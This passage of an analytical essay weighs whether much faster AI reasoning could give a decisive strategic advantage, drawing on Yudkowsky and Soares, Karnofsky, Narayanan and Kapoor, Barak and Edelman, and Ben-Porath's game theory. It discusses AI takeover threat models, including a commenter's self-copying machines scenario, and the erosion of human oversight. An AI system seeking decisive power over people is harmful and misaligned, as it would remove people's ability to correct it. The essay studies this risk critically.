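5. The lead lasts long enough to matter.

Large speed-ups look physically possible, but the 10,000-fold figure is for transistors, and the fastest service on sale in 2026 ran at about ten times the usual speed of frontier models. More reasoning steps improve play in most games and answers in many language models, though each added step usually helps less. Some of the improvement carries over outside games, but it can be reduced to very little by limits on forecasting and, as Amdahl's law implies, by time spent waiting on things that faster reasoning doesn't speed up.

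All five premises are matters of degree. Weak versions are enough to predict that a fast AI system will win more contracts than its competitors, but predicting a decisive strategic advantage requires strong versions of all five, including the last two, which have been tested much less than the others.

### People, copies and tools

In chess and Go, rivals offset a moderate speed-up with more processors, better judgement or an attack on a blind spot. Outside games, they can also use resources unrelated to thinking. If one ferry company has ten boats and another has one, the second can't carry ten boatloads at eight in the morning, even with a perfect timetable.

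Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't expect such offsets to work against advanced AI. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they argue that a large lead in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage. Groups of people have often used fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate others. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. They add that small advantages can compound very quickly, and that AI's advantages look large. Besides thinking faster, AI systems could work without sleep, copy themselves and share what each copy had learned.

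They also reject the idea that people could keep up by enhancing themselves. Another page of their supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, compares this to fitting a horse with the machinery of 1908 so it could compete with Ford's Model T. A part-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers will build the racing car first.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman ability. He argues that AI systems about as capable as humans could outnumber us and control more resources, and could then win if they acted together. If he is right, people can't rely on greater numbers to offset faster thinking. But the faster a developer runs each copy, the fewer copies it can run on the same chips.

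Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that the important thing is power, not intelligence, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power because they have better tools and knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI system would be more intelligent.

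"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that computers beat people at chess because people think slowly. But it argues that "speed limitations are irrelevant in most areas", since few tasks need rapid sequential calculation or very fast reactions. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, it says engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole system.

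Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, especially people who work in teams with simple software. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in both areas is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have given people the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their claim was not about unaided brains. Better polls and better training improve forecasts, and AI may contribute to both, but those improvements would help human forecasters too. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast nearly as accurately as the data allows, unlike in chess, where a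 great deal of computation gives a decisive advantage.

Chess shows how this kind of offset can disappear. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. *Cyborg Periods*, an essay on how AI overtakes people in one field after another, calls the time when mixed teams do best the "cyborg period". It puts chess, Go and shogi beyond that period, trading and programming within it, and high-level decisions in organisations before it. After the period ends, a rival can still respond with its own AI, but the contest is then between AI systems, and a side that keeps a person involved may slow its system down.

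Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They say that a person who has to approve every action either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with fewer safeguards. They prefer lighter forms of control, such as audits and monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens. O'Reilly, in a largely sympathetic response, thinks they give too little attention to the risks of acting at volumes and speeds that were never possible before.

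I think the present lack of demand for fast sequential reasoning tells us little about whether it would be useful. Nobody plans to fit a year of thinking in before Monday's fare change, because nobody has ever been able to. People all think at roughly the same rate, so they arrange their work so that it doesn't require more speed.

The conquistadors are weak evidence on the other side. Steel and horses helped them in Mexico, but so did smallpox, which killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of local allies who wanted the Aztec empire to fall. Their victory shows that a small force can win when its opponents fail to combine, but we can't tell from it how much better planning contributed, as opposed to disease and alliances. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, calls the power of a superintelligence the strongest part of the book's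 case. But that part concerns a mind smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and rivals might have more ways to compensate if a mind were only faster.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields but doubt that strategy will be one of them. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the work on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software, and long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. An AI system might be far better than people at short-term work and only slightly better, if at all, at running a company for ten years.

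Their reason is that the world is unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until both do no better than the average for the season. They expect the same in economics and politics, where many people respond to one another. Beyond some horizon, extra information-processing adds almost no advantage. They cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty, where effort helps most.

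Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The first firm's advisers can simulate the effects of a decision and explain it in terms people understand, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive would add to this only if it found strategies with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through thousands of variations. The firm would have to follow such a strategy for years without understanding it. Barak and Edelman doubt that these strategies would work in such an uncertain world, or that a sensible board would agree to them.

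Their evidence from human leaders comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
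| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. A score of 0.85 is higher than about 80 percent of men's scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1 percent.

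The same figures partly support the opposite view, because chief executives of larger companies scored higher. Averages for an occupation also don't show how much ability improves performance within it. Boards may choose people for their ambition, experience or connections, and many of the highest scorers may prefer medicine. Barak and Edelman answer that companies pay chief executives so much that they would be unlikely to overlook an easy way to find better ones. That is reasonable, but boards may find it hard to tell who is better, since Barak and Edelman also say that chief executives' performance is hard to evaluate.

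The narrow range of the data is a more serious problem. The test scores compare people who differ by one or two standard deviations, and none of them could do a year's thinking in a week. Barak and Edelman argue for extending the pattern. They say that once a computing system is flexible enough to carry out any computation, its limits come from its total resources, not from the complexity of its parts. They think humanity passed that threshold long ago, so they see no reason to expect a second leap like the one from apes to people. Even if they are right, a system could still plan better than a human organisation if it had far more resources.

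Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none would. Another doubted that scientists and engineers pursue only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and it wasn't obvious at first that the outline would be useful.

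People also disagree about whether AI would learn to strategise at all. *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, predicts that AI systems will be brilliant at some things and poor at others, just as Bobby Fischer excelled at chess but believed conspiracy theories. It therefore predicts that they will be bad at tasks nobody built them for, such as conquering the world. A reply notes that developers may well train AI in strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations because these skills are valuable, and that many of them would also be used in conquest.

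When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was a leading language model, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games. The later success of reasoning models weakens their claims about training but not their point about unpredictability, which would hold for any planner.

That point mainly limits what a faster thinker gains from longer plans. It applies much less to a planner who uses her speed to revise fares every day or to counter a fare cut before it starts, since neither requires a forecast for next year. Barak and Edelman would reply that her rival can buy short-term AI too. Their evidence makes it unlikely that elaborate ten-year plans would be the main source of an AI system's power, but they haven't shown that a fast planner would gain little overall.

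### Whether the lead would last

A temporary lead can be enough if its holder uses it to gain something permanent. With a 52-fold speed-up, a three-month lead gives a planner 13 years of thinking before rivals have the same technology. If the planner can use those years to become faster still, the gap may grow instead of closing.

An advantage from better planning can compound even if the planner itself does not improve. Suppose two ferry companies serving the same island start at the same size, and good planning lets one grow by 20 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent. After ten years, the first will be about 2.4 times as large as the second. But the island has a limited number of passengers. Once the company has bought the best mooring and won the most profitable customers, the next boat will earn less, and the company's growth will slow whatever its planner does.

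Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage relies heavily on a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it within days or hours. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that even if this happened, gaining power would probably take years or decades. New technologies need experiments and prototypes. Their owner then needs energy, raw materials, factories and usually permits, and can't safely ignore governments until it can resist them.

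In the comments, one reader imagined an AI system that orders a little custom-made protein by post and uses it to build machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds. Two hours would allow 72 doublings, multiplying the original material by about 5 × 10^21, which the reader thought was enough for a million nuclear missiles. Another reader replied that the uranium would have to come from somewhere, and estimated that extracting it would take more seawater than the Mediterranean holds. That reader's own concentration figures give about half the Mediterranean, which is still a serious obstacle. The first reader answered that a superintelligence could choose weapons that need less material. Faster reasoning alone would not supply the self-copying machines, and nobody knows how much of inventing them is thinking and how much is experiment.

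Rivals may also catch up without repeating the leader's work. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, and that undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics although it took humanity thousands of years to discover. If the faster ferry planner finds a better timetable, she has to publish it, and her rival can copy it the same afternoon. He can't as easily copy her ability to find the next one, but that ability may not stay exclusive, since AI companies already sell faster versions of their models to anyone who will pay.

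A visible lead could provoke rivals to act before it becomes decisive. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that countries facing a rival's superintelligence would have reason to consider preventive action, including war, because waiting might leave them unable to act. A leader whose advantage depends on a few large data centres would be especially vulnerable. Secrecy would reduce the danger, but using an advantage makes it hard to hide.

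The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein distinguish between a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence shapes the future, and one in which several do. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) considers it possible that many AI systems would settle into a fairly stable mixture of competition and cooperation. Faster reasoning could lead to either outcome. If faster systems are much better at making themselves faster, the first to get ahead may stay ahead. If each improvement is harder than the last, or depends on chips and experiments that everyone has to wait for, the followers should narrow the gap.

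*AI is Not Normal Technology* warns that effects that arrive gradually at first may not stay gradual. This is a fair objection to treating the present pace as permanent, but it isn't evidence that the pace will change. The claim that speed alone would give a lasting lead is the least supported part of the argument. The leader would have to turn faster thinking into lasting power before rivals could copy, buy or sabotage the capability, and none of the evidence measures whether it could do so.

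### What game theory proves about unequal reasoners

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) proves a precise result about how much more complex a player's strategies must be than an opponent's for the player to benefit. It appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1993.

An *automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the present state and the opponent's last move. The states are the machine's only memory. The strategy "Keep fares high until the rival cuts them, then keep them low for ever" needs two states, one for each fare.

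Let G be a zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses. Its value, V(G), is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee in a single round by choosing the right probabilities for each move. Now suppose the players repeat G forever. The first player chooses an automaton with n states, the second chooses one with m states, and both may choose at random. The payoff is the long-run average per round, and V(n, m) is the value of this repeated game.

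Ben-Porath's main theorem covers any rule Q(n) for the size of the second player's automaton. If Q(n) is at least n, and

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞

then

V(n, Q(n)) → V(G)

As the automata grow, the advantage from the second player's extra states therefore vanishes, provided that their number grows more slowly than exponentially, as n² and n¹⁰⁰ do. Ben-Porath also proved that enough extra states do help. If the second player has more than about e^(cn ln n) states, where c is a constant that depends on the game, the first player can guarantee only what it would get if the second player always saw its move before replying.

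The game of odds and evens shows why. Each player shows one or two fingers. The first player wins a point from the second if the total is odd and loses one to the second if it is even. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by showing one or two fingers with equal probability, so V(G) = 0.

An automaton with one state always shows the same number of fingers. An automaton with two states can beat it in every round after the first. The two-state automaton starts by showing one finger, keeps showing one if its opponent shows one, and switches permanently to two if its opponent shows two.

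With n states, the smaller player can toss a coin n times and build an automaton that repeats the results in order forever. To predict its moves perfectly, the larger machine has to store which of the 2^n possible sequences the automaton is playing. That takes n bits, and a machine with m states can store only log₂ m. If the sequence has 1,000 moves, a machine with a million states can store about 20 of the 1,000 bits it needs, or 2 percent. It may do only slightly better than chance.

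Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, worked out more exactly how many states a machine needs to win this game. To beat every n-state automaton in all but a finite number of rounds, it needs nearly 2^n states when n is large, and 2^n multiplied by some fixed power of n is enough. By that measure, a machine would need roughly a million states to beat every 20-state opponent and a trillion to beat every 40-state opponent.

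These results concern memory, not speed. Each automaton makes one move per round, and the time it takes doesn't matter. Ben-Porath also distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing one, and his theorem doesn't account for the complexity of choosing. It assumes each player can consider every automaton up to that player's size limit. A serial speed-up mainly helps with choosing a strategy, and it adds no states to the automaton. So the theorem doesn't show that a faster planner gains little, or that a planner would need an exponential speed-up to gain a lot.

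In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who chooses at random with the right probabilities can't do worse on average than the value of the game, however fast the opponent thinks. Anyone can work out those probabilities for odds and evens. Nobody has worked out the best strategy for chess, even though it needs no randomness, so a faster player has plenty of room to win. Speed should therefore matter more in zero-sum contests where a safe strategy takes more calculation to find.

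### Bargaining and commitment

Most dealings between rivals are not zero-sum. Suppose both ferry companies sail at eight and ten, and the faster planner notices that passengers would travel more often if one company moved its boats to nine and eleven. If this earns the companies an extra $100,000 a year between them, her planning has helped both, but it doesn't determine how they divide the money. Her rival can refuse the change unless she offers him a good share.

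Ben-Porath extended his theorem to games like this. In a two-player repeated game where neither automaton is exponentially larger than the other, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those of players with no limit on complexity. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Almost any achievable pair of payoffs can result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee by itself, so the larger automaton may get the higher payoff or the lower one.

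More reasoning can even leave both sides worse off. Suppose the two companies earn more when both keep fares high, but each can gain in any week by cutting its own. They know that they will compete for exactly 100 weeks. In the last week both will cut fares, since neither can retaliate afterwards. Nothing they do in week 99 can prevent that, so they will cut fares then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so they cut fares from the start. Ben-Porath describes Abraham Neyman's result that even very generous limits on complexity can make cooperation possible in this kind of game. In the simplest case, an automaton with too few states to count to 100 can't save its fare cut for the final week. Companies limited in this way can keep fares high and earn more, while their passengers pay more.

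Commitment can also matter more than calculation. Suppose the harbour has enough passengers for only one new boat at seven in the morning. The table shows what the faster planner and her rival would earn, in that order.

| | Rival sails | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| She sails | −5, −5 | +10, 0 |
| She stays out | 0, +10 | 0, 0 |

If her rival signs a lease that he can't cancel and shows it to her, she knows he will sail whatever she does. She can then enter and lose five, or stay out and earn nothing, so staying out is best however long she thinks about it. Her good judgement even helps him, because he can count on her to see this. The economist Thomas Schelling made famous the general point that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down.

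Thinking faster would help her if it let her sign a lease before her rival. But she also needs a boat owner willing to sign and a way to convince her rival that the lease is real, and neither depends much on how fast she thinks. If both companies hurry and sign on the same day, they both lose.

Whether rivals leave a fast planner alone also depends partly on whether they trust its promises. A country that expects a competitor to become much stronger may prefer an agreement to a war, but only if it believes the competitor will keep the agreement once it no longer has to. Faster thinking helps the stronger side draft better terms, but it doesn't make its promise more believable. Inspectors, shared control of the data centres or a treaty enforced by other powers might make the promise more believable, but they would take as long to set up as they do now.
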